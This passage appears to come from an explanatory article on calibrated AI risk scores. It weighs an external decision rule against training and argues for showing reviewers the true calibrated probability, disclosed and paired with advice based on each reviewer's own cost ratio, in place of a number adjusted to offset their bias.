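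For a yes-or-no release decision, there is currently better evidence for the external rule. A company can inspect the rule, change the costs immediately and test the probability separately. Training may still help produce a better probability, which is what the selector does.

### Changing what people see

Software can release or withhold an answer, but a person who makes the final decision can ignore any threshold. Adjusting the displayed number to offset that person's bias might help them, but it can lead others to worse decisions. Suppose a reviewer with a ratio of 0.3 treats a stated 40% as if it were 25% and releases System B's flagged answers. Showing 60% instead might persuade them to review those answers, but a colleague who has a ratio of 0.5 and takes the number at face value would then order unnecessary reviews. Any software that used the adjusted number would also be working from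 the wrong probability.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any version altered for teaching. For decisions, a display could show the calibrated risk beside a recommendation based on the user's own ratio, such as "40% risk: review". The reviewer would not need to do the arithmetic, and a colleague with a different ratio would see the same risk with different advice. Tests with the staff who will use the display should measure whether they follow such advice more reliably than a bare number, over enough cases for false alarms to affect their behaviour.
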